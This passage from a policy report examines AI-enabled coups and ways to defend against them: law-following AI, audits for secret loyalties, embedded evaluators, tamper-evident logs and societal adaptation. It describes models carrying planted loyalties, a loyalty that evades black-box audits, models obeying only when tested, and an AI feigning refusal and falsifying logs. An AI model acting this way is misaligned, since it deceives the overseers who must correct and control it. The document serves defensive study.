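Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three routes to seizing power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Davidson discusses the paper in the AXRP episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

In the first route, a head of state openly replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the chain of command, perhaps for the sake of efficiency. This is dangerous even if nothing is hidden, because soldiers and officials sometimes refuse orders and these systems would not.

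The second threat is that AI models could have secret loyalties. An insider at an AI company, a hacker or a foreign spy could train a model to serve one person while it appears to work normally. The army might then test it, find nothing wrong and install it widely. If the model also helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

The third route is exclusive access, in which a small group in a company or government keeps the most capable models for itself and uses them to plan strategy, break into computers, design weapons or persuade people. If AI does most AI research, a lead of a few months could grow into one that no rival can close. The routes can also be combined. For example, a chief executive could use exclusive access to plant loyalties in the systems the company sells to the army.

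The argument depends on five premises: AI can do the work of people who might refuse to take part, governments hand that work over to it, the AI obeys, a few people control it, and nobody stops them in time. If each premise had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, all five would have about a 3% chance of being true together. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that someone can doubt every premise and still want some protection against a dictatorship that might never end.

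A plotter doesn't have to replace everyone. Cutting the number of people needed from ten thousand to a few hundred would let the plotter choose only loyal people. This answers the objection to the first premise that guarding prisoners is physical work, which robots still do badly.

Przeworski and colleagues (2000) found that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. But that record comes from a world in which every plotter needed many helpers. It is better evidence that rich democracies will resist handing over those helpers' work than that they would survive doing so.

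Competition makes it harder to seize power through exclusive access, because several companies have models of similar ability. It does little against the other two routes. A president commands the whole army no matter how many companies supply it, and a secret loyalty can spread through a product that is no better than its rivals.

Another objection is that the AI might not hand over the power it seized. Someone who replaces most human helpers with machines has few people to check on the machines. That risk should deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one could go ahead and leave the country ruled by a system that nobody controls. Funders who worry mainly about AI systems acting on their own therefore have a reason to support some of the same defences, especially audits that search for hidden objectives of any kind.

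### Which defence blocks which route

| Defence | Route it mainly blocks | Maturity in late 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses illegal orders | Open loyalty to a leader | Legal theory and early research | Both: refusals are unreliable, and leaders must accept a service that can refuse them |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Secret loyalties | Laboratory experiments | Technical first, then access to the models |
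| Logs and multi-person approval | Open loyalty and exclusive access | Well-tested parts, with little sign of use on government AI | Political |
| Several military suppliers | Secret loyalties | Familiar purchasing practice | Political, because of cost, and technical where suppliers share components |
| Strong AI for legislatures, courts and journalists | Exclusive access | Easy for public models, rare for the strongest | Political and commercial |

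### AI that refuses illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should refuse illegal orders, as police officers are supposed to. It defines these agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. Under the proposal, an agent would have legal duties without being a legal person with rights, and developers would train it to put those duties above its instructions. For government work, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that someone should also have to verify that an agent obeys the law before it receives any official power.

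Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a precedent for giving AI systems legal duties without making them legal persons in Spain's "entities without legal personality". An estate that no heir has yet accepted, for example, can owe tax. Hernandez Delgado is more worried about the engineering, because a model may obey the law only when it detects that it is being tested.

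O'Keefe and colleagues call their account "only a first step". In May 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 30 authors, still described the technology as "plausibly desirable" rather than as something a government could buy.

Leaders can also change the law. In March 1933 the Enabling Act let Hitler's cabinet legislate without parliament, and an AI that followed statutes mechanically would have served that cabinet, as most German officials did. Holding an AI to a few firm constitutional limits would be safer than having it obey whatever laws are in force. Outsiders could test thousands of times whether it follows a rule as narrow as "Never help to detain a sitting legislator without the assembly's consent".

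A leader could also split an illegal order into harmless-looking tasks for separate AI agents. One might find 40 addresses, another plan routes and a third book vehicles, and none would have enough information to recognise a coup. The check therefore has to happen at the last step, when somebody authorises the detention. Agents would also rely on a legal database to know what the courts have decided, and whoever maintains it could insert a forged ruling. Courts could reduce that risk by digitally signing their judgments.

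### Searching for secret loyalties

Researchers study hidden objectives in language models by planting them and asking others to find them. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, did not.

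A model's loyalty to a person may be harder to find when it affects behaviour only in narrow circumstances. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes how such a loyalty evaded detection in tests of five methods that rely only on a model's outputs. If auditors could only talk to a model, their failure to find a loyalty is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Auditors need the training data, the records of who changed it, and the model itself, all of which a company keeps on its own premises.

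External evaluators also need to start testing early. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested only the finished model, shortly before release. By then, staff may have used it internally for months, and a badly behaved version could already have tampered with its successor.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

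Since October 2026, two leading companies have been giving outsiders internal access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The company compared the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in big banks. The terms quoted in Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) give Anthropic no veto over publication. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

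A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give further conditions. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes more of Apollo's conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

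| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them unreleased, and selected test records |
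| What the company can remove | Preset categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits | None on publication beyond those redactions | No use of what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No published results about unreleased models, and OpenAI approves the staff |

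The ban on publishing results about unreleased models matters most for coups, because a group with exclusive access would use those models. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside management will read it, but the public and the legislature will not.

Redaction can also remove most of the evidence for a report's conclusions while leaving the conclusions in place. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), a broader right than the one in the new arrangement. It cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The published report still includes the finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI helped with the research. That finding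 bears on whether one company could get far ahead of all the others.

A committee of the British parliament then asked for the full text. On 4 December White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused, saying the missing material could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, requesting a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne has the stronger argument. Parliaments already read military secrets under restriction, and a legislature cannot check a company's power if it has to take the company's word for how fast that power is growing.

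Other critics doubt the assessors themselves. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, too close socially to Anthropic's staff, and dependent on permission that Anthropic can withdraw. METR has disclosed the social ties. The dependence on permission is the most serious problem, because access that a company can withdraw is least dependable when the company has something to hide. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that Anthropic has already refused an outside review, declining in September to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute.

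OpenAI's programme is narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one safety researcher complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. This would hinder a search for a secret loyalty, because the best lead might come from a nervous engineer. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

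The announced assessments mostly test whether models deceive people or work against their developer's intentions, which is different from looking for a loyalty that the developer's own chief executive planted. The foundation's fourth proposal, to audit for secret loyalties, would therefore add to these assessments, but a grant cannot guarantee auditors access to a company. The safest first use of the money is to pay researchers to plant loyalties in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and try to detect them. This work needs nobody's permission, and it would produce trained auditors and tested methods by the time a law or contract grants access to companies.

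### Approvals, logs, suppliers and access

Requiring several people to approve an order restores some of the chances for refusal that are lost when AI replaces the people who would carry it out. Suppose three of five officials must sign before an AI system may carry out a sensitive order, and each would sign an illegal one 30% of the time. If they decide independently, an illegal order passes about 16% of the time. If the leader replaces two of the five with loyalists who always sign, only one of the other three has to sign, and the chance rises to 66%. Who appoints the signers matters more than how many there are. Approval rules also usually cover carrying out an order but not the decision to give it. The American nuclear system, for example, requires two people at each step of a launch but lets the president make the decision alone.

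A log helps only if the leader cannot rewrite it. Engineers can make each entry include a hash of the entry before it, so that changing an old order alters every later hash. If a court and the opposition hold copies of the latest hash, they can detect the change. Web browsers already rely on similar public logs to detect forged website certificates. The technology is ready, but governments have to agree to record orders they might later regret.

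Buying military AI from several suppliers limits how much of the force one secret loyalty can affect. With three equal suppliers, a single corrupt one controls a third of the systems, and the army can have one company's AI check orders that pass through another's. This works only if the suppliers are independent, because three products built on the same underlying model would share its loyalty. Having several suppliers also doesn't protect against the open route, because the head of state commands all three systems. It can also make it easier for a government to drop a supplier whose rules restrict it. In February 2026 the US government told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to lift its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

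Wider access to AI models helps the people who would have to resist a seizure of power. If the executive can draft a hundred emergency decrees overnight, a court with ordinary software cannot review them all before they take effect. Giving judges, legislators and investigative journalists models as strong as the executive's would cost little, but it conflicts with trusted-access schemes. A sensible compromise is to give these institutions the strongest models for legal, financial and investigative work while withholding the most hazardous cyber and biological capabilities.

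### An order to detain the legislators

Suppose a prime minister faces a confidence vote in a parliament where the opposition has 110 votes and the government has 90. During the night, the prime minister orders the security service to detain 40 opposition members, which would let the government win by 90 to 70. AI agents run the service's surveillance, planning and dispatch, and a few dozen human officers make the arrests.

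| Safeguard | How it should act | Who could disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | Refuses, because the constitution protects legislators from arrest | A minister who can replace the model or load a forged court order |
| Multi-person approval | Blocks the detentions until a judge and the speaker of parliament sign | The prime minister, if an emergency decree can waive the signatures |
| Outside log | Sends every order to the courts and parliament at once | Technicians who cut the connection |
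| A second supplier's AI | Flags that searches and vehicles are converging on legislators | Whoever controls both contracts |
| Human officers | Refuse, delay or warn the targets | The prime minister, by choosing loyalists or buying robots |
| Legislators and journalists | Spread the alarm and hold the vote early, if necessary online | The service, by shutting down the networks |

South Korea went through something close to this with human forces. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag lawmakers out. Within about two and a half hours, 190 of the 300 members had got in and voted unanimously to end martial law. They needed 151 votes, so the motion would have failed if the troops had kept out 40 more members. The Constitutional Court later partly credited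 the outcome to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

An AI-run service would carry out its orders in full, and it might find all 40 legislators before any of them woke up. Most of the safeguards in the table also share a weakness, which is that the prime minister has authority over the building, the contracts and the technicians. The speaker and the courts should therefore hold the approval keys. The system should also fail closed, so that the vehicles will not move if someone removes the signature check. The log can work on the same principle by sending the courts a message every minute, so that a cut connection alerts them.

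A model with a secret loyalty would defeat a different set of safeguards. It could pretend to refuse orders, send them another way and falsify the log, unless separate software keeps it. But the officers would still have to make the arrests. The most dependable defence may therefore be the least technical, a law that reserves the jobs of arresting, guarding and shooting people for humans. Humans are slower and more expensive than machines, which would make a coup harder to carry out.

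### Bostrom's urn and Buterin's objection

Some defences against other threats make a coup easier. Bostrom gives the strongest case for accepting that risk in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some metal, glass and electricity. He hypothesises that continued invention will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes, no authority can settle global problems, and people have very varied motives.

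If one person in a million would use such a weapon, 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion would use it. To expect fewer than one success, the authorities would have to stop more than 99.98% of them. Ordinary policing is far less effective than that, so Bostrom considers a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones and AI looks for signs of danger. He doesn't recommend building it now, and he lists tyranny among its risks.

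With the same numbers, a system that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of innocent people would produce 8 million false suspects, or a thousand for every real attacker. Some organisation would have to decide what to do with each of them, and it would also know a great deal about everybody else.

The d/acc programme is based on Buterin's objection that central authority is often itself the danger. This applies even to democracies with courts, elections and a free press. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King an anonymous package containing recordings from its surveillance of him, apparently to drive him to suicide.

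The disagreement depends on probabilities that nobody can measure. Suppose total surveillance cut the chance of a civilisation-ending attack this century from 5% to 1%, but raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 2% to 8%. The combined risk would rise from 7% to 9%. If the initial chance of attack were 20%, surveillance would look much better. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest for weapons that anyone could make at home by following what Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin, if any such recipe exists. Engineered pandemics, the closest candidate, still require buying materials such as synthetic DNA, and those purchases can be checked by monitoring a few hundred suppliers instead of 8 billion people.

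### Monitoring that reveals less

Privacy-preserving monitoring aims to detect threats without compiling records on everyone. For example, an airport sniffer dog indicates whether a bag contains explosives without revealing anything about the owner's letters or medicines.

Cryptography can also limit who can read sensitive data. SecureDNA, a free system for checking DNA orders, scrambles each order with a key split among several servers, then compares the result with a scrambled list of dangerous sequences. No single server can read the order, so the supplier's trade secrets stay private, and customers cannot read the list.

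Even when a search system keeps people's data private, whoever controls it can misuse it by changing what it looks for. In 2021 Apple announced a system to detect known images of child abuse on customers' phones without reading their other photographs. Critics replied that a government could demand that Apple add other images, such as a protest poster, and that the encryption would hide the change from users. Apple dropped the plan in 2022. Whoever runs such a system should therefore have to publish the rules for adding items, obtain several independent signatures for each change, and let outside experts inspect the list.

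Designers can also make a central power hard to use against chosen targets. Buterin's emergency brake for AI would require large AI chips to receive regular signatures from several international bodies to keep running. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not switch off one opponent's computers without stopping all the others. A ruler would gain much less from capturing that power than from capturing a system that can target individuals.

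The compromise is good enough for DNA orders and large stocks of AI chips, where the dangerous items have a definite form and the list of them changes slowly. It is much weaker for private messages. A model has to interpret a message to judge whether the sender is planning an attack, and the model's owner could retrain it overnight to flag plans for a labour strike without any change visible to the people whose messages it scans.

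## Preparing society for attacks that get through

No combination of the defences described so far will stop every attack. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life, so a country's gains from AI will depend partly on how much it loses to accidents and misuse. If attackers lock a hospital's records, the disruption can last an afternoon or four months, depending largely on how well the staff prepared.

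### Avoid, defend, remedy

Governments and companies can limit which abilities AI systems have and who gets them. They can also accept that a dangerous ability will spread, and change the rest of society so that the ability does less harm. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call the second approach adaptation and argue for much more of it. They compare it to Britain's response to cars, where speed limits and safety campaigns helped to reduce pedestrian deaths. They expect limits on AI to become less practical as training gets cheaper, because governments would have to oversee ever smaller developers.

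The framework follows a harm through five stages: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Adaptation acts on the last three stages. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive, defence stops it from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

Suppose a small extremist group uses a downloaded AI model to black out a region.

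| Stage | What happens | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The group plans the attack and looks for a way in | Avoid: take the grid's controls off the public internet, and agree with other countries to prosecute attackers |
| Initial harm | The group opens circuit breakers and cuts the power | Defend: find and patch flaws with AI, and share warnings between power companies |
| Impact | Hospitals, water pumps and phones stop working | Remedy: provide backup power, rehearse restarting the grid and compensate victims |

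Which category a measure falls into depends on what the planner counts as the initial harm. If the break-in itself counts, a barrier between the company's office network and its circuit breakers becomes a remedy. The framework is therefore most useful as a checklist. A planner can use it to notice that a plan has ten ways to keep attackers out and none to restore the power, but not to judge which measure is worth most. Bernardi and colleagues make no claims about the merits of their examples.

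They also describe a cycle of assessing the risks, choosing responses, and carrying them out while measuring whether they work. For example, the power company might learn that a new model can attack its type of control system and decide to train crews to operate substations by hand. In the first drill, the crews reach only eight of twelve substations within two hours, so the company moves two crews closer and repeats the drill.

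### How long defenders have

The adaptation window is the time between a dangerous capability first existing and its becoming widely available. The idea comes from Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), which calls it an "adaptation buffer". Once one developer reaches a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls quickly, so keeping a fixed ability away from terrorists forever would mean watching more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even with a real physical bottleneck.

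Toner would rather use the gap between the leading models and the widely available ones to prepare. Several groups have measured that gap by comparing closed models with open-weight ones. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) did so for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between the leading closed models of March (157) and April (162). They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

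Criminals may have had to wait less than six months for an open-weight model with hacking abilities comparable to those of closed models. Z.ai said in mid-August that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If it kept to that schedule, anyone could download the model about five months after the comparable closed ones came out. That is consistent with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which in July put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that an open-weight model whose weights came out in November matched a closed one from June.

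The gap is shorter for general AI ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months for early 2026, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated 93 days on 3 December.

The window of six and a half months is about 198 days. Suppose a defender with early access finds a flaw in hospital software on the first day. If the maintainers take as long as PHP's did, the fix arrives after 71 days. By the British estimate given earlier, a tenth of devices may still lack the patch four months (about 122 days) after that, on day 193. If the defender finds the flaw a week later, patching takes until after the window closes. If the window is only four months, this happens even with a flaw found on the first day.

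Some defenders can move much faster. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined. But most copies of Firefox update automatically, while hospital equipment generally doesn't. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that even Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update slowly.

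Publishing a fix can also end the window early for that flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the code for Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### What has to start before the capability exists

If a defence takes longer to build than the window lasts, work has to begin before the capability exists, earlier by at least the building time minus the lag. The table uses a lag of 6.5 months for cyber defences and four months for biological ones. The biological figure is less certain, though The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that an earlier GLM model was only a few months behind on biological tasks too, and refused none of the risky ones it was given.

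| Defence | Time needed | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patch in American federal agencies | 8 days, the PHP2Shell deadline | After the capability appears |
| Repair and installation in hospitals, as above | 6.3 months | As soon as it appears |
| New American rules on synthetic DNA | 11 months from announcement to full effect | 7 months before |
| Respirators for 10 million essential workers | 20 months, if factories can spare 500,000 a month (an illustrative rate) | 16 months before |
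| European Union law on the cybersecurity of essential services (NIS2) | 46 months from proposal to the deadline for national laws | About 40 months before |
| The slowest measures in RAND's biological strategy | More than 48 months | More than 44 months before |

The figure of 46 months for the law underestimates the delay, because most member states missed the deadline. Rules also take time to draft before anyone announces them. In biology, defenders may have more time than the model lag suggests, because attackers also need materials and laboratory skill, but nobody knows how much more.

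A funder can lengthen the window at either end. Delaying wide release pushes back the end, but Z.ai's two-week delay added only about 7% to a window of six and a half months. Forecasting brings the start forward, because defenders can begin once they know what is coming. Toner favours trials that measure how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks, and judged in spring 2025 that the warning about novices making known pathogens was already clear. The American DNA rules take full effect about 30 months after that judgement.

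### Keeping services running

The best evidence on recovery comes from real failures, many of which had nothing to do with AI.

In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The utilities then ran parts of the network manually for weeks because the attackers had damaged the control equipment. A more automated grid might have taken longer to restore, because fewer workers would have known how to operate the switches.

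Hospitals need their own power until the grid is restored. Marqusee and Jenket (2020) estimated that a well-maintained diesel generator has about an 80% chance of running through a two-week blackout. With a second generator that can also carry the whole load, the chance that at least one keeps running rises to 96%, provided they don't fail for the same reason. During Hurricane Sandy in 2012, flooding disabled the fuel pumps at a New York hospital whose generators were upstairs, and staff had to carry patients down dark stairwells.

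Many towns keep about a day's supply of water in raised tanks, which flows without pumps. If an attack stops the pumps, staff have roughly a day to restart them by hand, which they can do if they have practised and the valves still have handles.

The NotPetya attack of 2017 wiped the computers of the shipping company Maersk. Maersk's engineers could rebuild the network only because a server in Ghana, offline during a power cut, held the one surviving copy of the company's user accounts. They reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Deliberately keeping an offline copy would have given Maersk the same protection.

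Backups work much better when attackers can't reach them. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, 46% of ransomware victims with intact backups recovered within a week, compared with 26% of those whose backups the attackers had damaged. Some of the difference may arise because better-run organisations are probably better at both protecting backups and recovering quickly. Practising recovery matters even when victims get a decryption key. In May 2021 the gang that attacked Ireland's health service handed over the key for free after six days, but staff took until September to decrypt every server.

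Outside help can run short when many victims need it at once. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that emergency cyber teams were strained during the disclosures of October 2026. A hospital that plans to call a specialist firm should find out how many other hospitals plan to do the same.

In 2006 California bought mobile hospitals and about 50 million N95 respirators. It stopped paying for their upkeep in 2011 to save at most $5.8 million a year, and in 2020 it had to compete with other buyers for masks. Grants for stockpiles should therefore also pay for storing, checking and replacing the supplies.

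**Emergency communications.** Emergency services need at least one channel that doesn't depend on the phone network, and a fast way to withdraw a false message. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, many mobile phone masts stopped working within hours as their batteries ran down. Battery radios kept working, and shops sold out of them. In 2018, officials in Hawaii took 38 minutes to correct a mistaken alert about an incoming missile, and the governor later admitted to not knowing the password for the official Twitter account.

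**Courts.** In October 2023, a cyberattack forced courts across Kansas to work on paper for weeks. Johnson County had not yet joined the state's central computer system, so it carried on as usual. Keeping some courts on separate systems costs money in ordinary years, but those courts can still issue urgent orders when the main system fails. Judges also need paper copies of the emergency rules and a known place to meet.

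**Elections.** Paper ballots let officials check a result without trusting any computer. In November 2020, Georgia recounted about five million presidential votes by hand in six days. The recount changed the statewide total by about 0.1% and confirmed the winner. If the evidence of interference is strong enough, a court can order another vote. Bernardi and colleagues note that this has happened in Malawi. The rerun there worked, but it came 13 months after the original 2019 election, and the incumbent who lost it had governed throughout. A continuity plan should specify who governs, and with what limits, until the second vote.

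Most of these measures help regardless of what caused the failure, and they concentrate little power. Paper procedures, drills and offline copies can also be ready within months, so a funder can start them even after a dangerous model has appeared.

### What officials lacked in the exercises

Unlike drills for power crews, which test whether people can do a task, exercises for senior officials test whether they can make decisions together. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten such exercises at RAND with 119 officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

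Participants most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning. They also asked for ways to track who was acquiring the weapons, and for more intelligence and counterintelligence work. Their recommendations depended heavily on four questions that they could not settle:

- Does AI merely make existing biological threats somewhat worse, or does it change them completely?
- Should the government restrict AI models or go after particular groups?
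- At what point should it threaten or use force?
- How much scientific and commercial progress should it give up for security?

A cabinet that first considers these questions during an outbreak could lose days debating them, so RAND proposes writing playbooks in advance. A playbook can set out which evidence would favour each course and who makes the decision, though it can't remove the disagreement.

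The exercises are weaker evidence about which capability would save the most lives, because the answer depends on the scenario. The scenario begins with an unintended release, so early detection is an obvious thing to want. A scenario about a coup would have produced a different list. RAND has varied the scenarios in the series. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. International groups have run similar exercises. For example, NTI (2025) took government and industry leaders through a case of AI-enabled biological misuse at the Munich Security Conference.

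An exercise does little good if nobody acts on its findings. In 2016, Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that its plans could not cope with a severe one. By June 2020, the government had completed only eight of the 22 resulting recommendations. Funders could hold back part of the money for a second exercise a year later, to check whether participants have fixed the problems found in the first.

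### Measuring a country's readiness

Exercises reach a few dozen people at a time. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring whole countries instead, with indicators in three categories. Vulnerability covers the background conditions that make harm more likely or worse. Coping capacity is what a country could use immediately after an attack, and adaptive capacity is its longer-term work to reduce the risk.

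| | Cyberattack | Chemical or biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services | Population health and density |
| Coping capacity | Share of systems with current patches, supply of security staff | Emergency plans, stocks of treatments |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future staff, security standards | Screening of DNA orders, long-term health planning |

The indicators are useful for finding gaps. In a trial on Australia, Gandhi and colleagues found room for improvement in medical stockpiles, screening of chemical and biological purchases, emergency training and the government's own cybersecurity. An AI company could also use such data before releasing a model to see where it might do the most damage.

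The same trial shows that the method is far from giving a reliable score, and Gandhi and colleagues didn't attempt one. They had no standard for how much resilience is enough, much of the data was old, and they found no cybersecurity index with usable detail. Some indicators are also only loosely related to what matters. The number of GitHub users, for example, might represent the supply of security professionals, but a country could double its users of this code-sharing website without gaining anyone able to restore a hospital's records.

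Covid tested an index of this kind, the Global Health Security Index, which was one of the Australian trial's sources. In 2019 it ranked the United States first in the world, but the country went on to have one of the highest death rates among rich nations. When Ledesma and colleagues (2023) adjusted for age and unreported deaths, they found that countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality. The index was therefore somewhat informative about countries on average but badly wrong about the United States. Counting laboratories and plans doesn't show whether leaders will use them or whether the public will cooperate.

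A funder could use the framework to choose questions, then answer the important ones with tests. For example, one indicator is whether the country has a plan for restarting the grid. A funder would learn much more by asking three power companies to restart an isolated section of it without outside power, and timing them.

### If powerful AI arrives before the defences

Many of the defences in this field take years, and some people expect AI to outperform humans at nearly everything sooner than that. In *d/acc*, Buterin describes this as the most compelling criticism of the original 2023 essay. The critics allowed three years until AI matches people generally and another three until it far surpasses them. They argued that on that schedule, speeding up good technology isn't enough and governments also have to slow down dangerous technology.

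The timetable above partly supports them. A law that takes 46 months fits into six years if work starts at once, but not into two. Toner concedes that adaptation may fail if AI advances very fast and several new threats arrive together. Adaptation is also meant to protect against people who misuse AI. Patches and respirators would still help against an AI system that escaped human control, but Toner is much less confident that society could adapt to that danger by the usual trial and error.

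Buterin's first reply is legal liability, which would make people pay for the damage their AI causes. Users would be liable first, because they decide what the system does, followed by the companies that offer or develop it, which have more money. Buterin also suggests holding the owners of hacked equipment liable if an AI uses it to cause a catastrophe. That would give every company with a large computer network a reason to secure it. But a poor hospital would suffer the attack and then be held liable for it, unless the rule required only affordable precautions. Liability also has little force against armies, which are usually exempt, or against disasters too large for anyone to pay for.

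The stronger measure is the emergency brake on large AI chips described earlier. Buterin would use it only if liability proved too weak. It would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years, exempting consumer devices. This would give society time for an emergency effort, on the theory that a year in "wartime mode" can achieve what a complacent society would take a century to do. Mozilla's fourteenfold increase in bug fixes is a more modest precedent, and it involved software, which engineers can copy instantly. Still, two years would be enough for the DNA rules and the respirators in the table, and for much of the work of equipping hospitals.

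Nobody has yet built a brake on computing power. It would need special hardware in new chips, international bodies that rivals trust, and agreement on when to use it. Chips already in use would have to be covered in some other way or left to wear out.

Proposals from inside the industry in 2026 are milder. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser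 to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it is supposed to restrain.

A wait of 60 to 90 days is short compared with most of the times in the table. It would take at least six such waits to gain the 16-month head start needed for the respirators. A rule that delays only frontier companies can also leave defenders with less time. Suppose American companies would reach a new ability in June and open-weight developers would reach it in December. If the rule delays only the American companies by three months, they reach it in September, the open-weight models still arrive in December, and defenders have three months with the new ability instead of six. The rule does less harm if open-weight developers depend on copying the leaders, because it then delays them too. A frontier-only rule might still be worthwhile for other reasons, such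 as giving a company time to notice that its own model is dangerous.

An international agreement or a brake on all large chips avoids this problem because it delays everyone who needs large amounts of computing power, but the delay is temporary. Buterin expects that whatever a supercomputer can do will run on a laptop about five years later, and he calls both liability and the brake stopgaps. The delay is useful to the extent that people use it to fit air filters, replace old hospital computers and train crews to run the grid by hand.

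## Ranking the candidates against each other

Air filters, newer hospital computers, trained grid crews, audits and signed messages all need funding from the same budget. A funder can compare them by estimating how much harm each would prevent per dollar. The estimates will be rough, but making them shows which assumptions the ranking depends on.

### The formula

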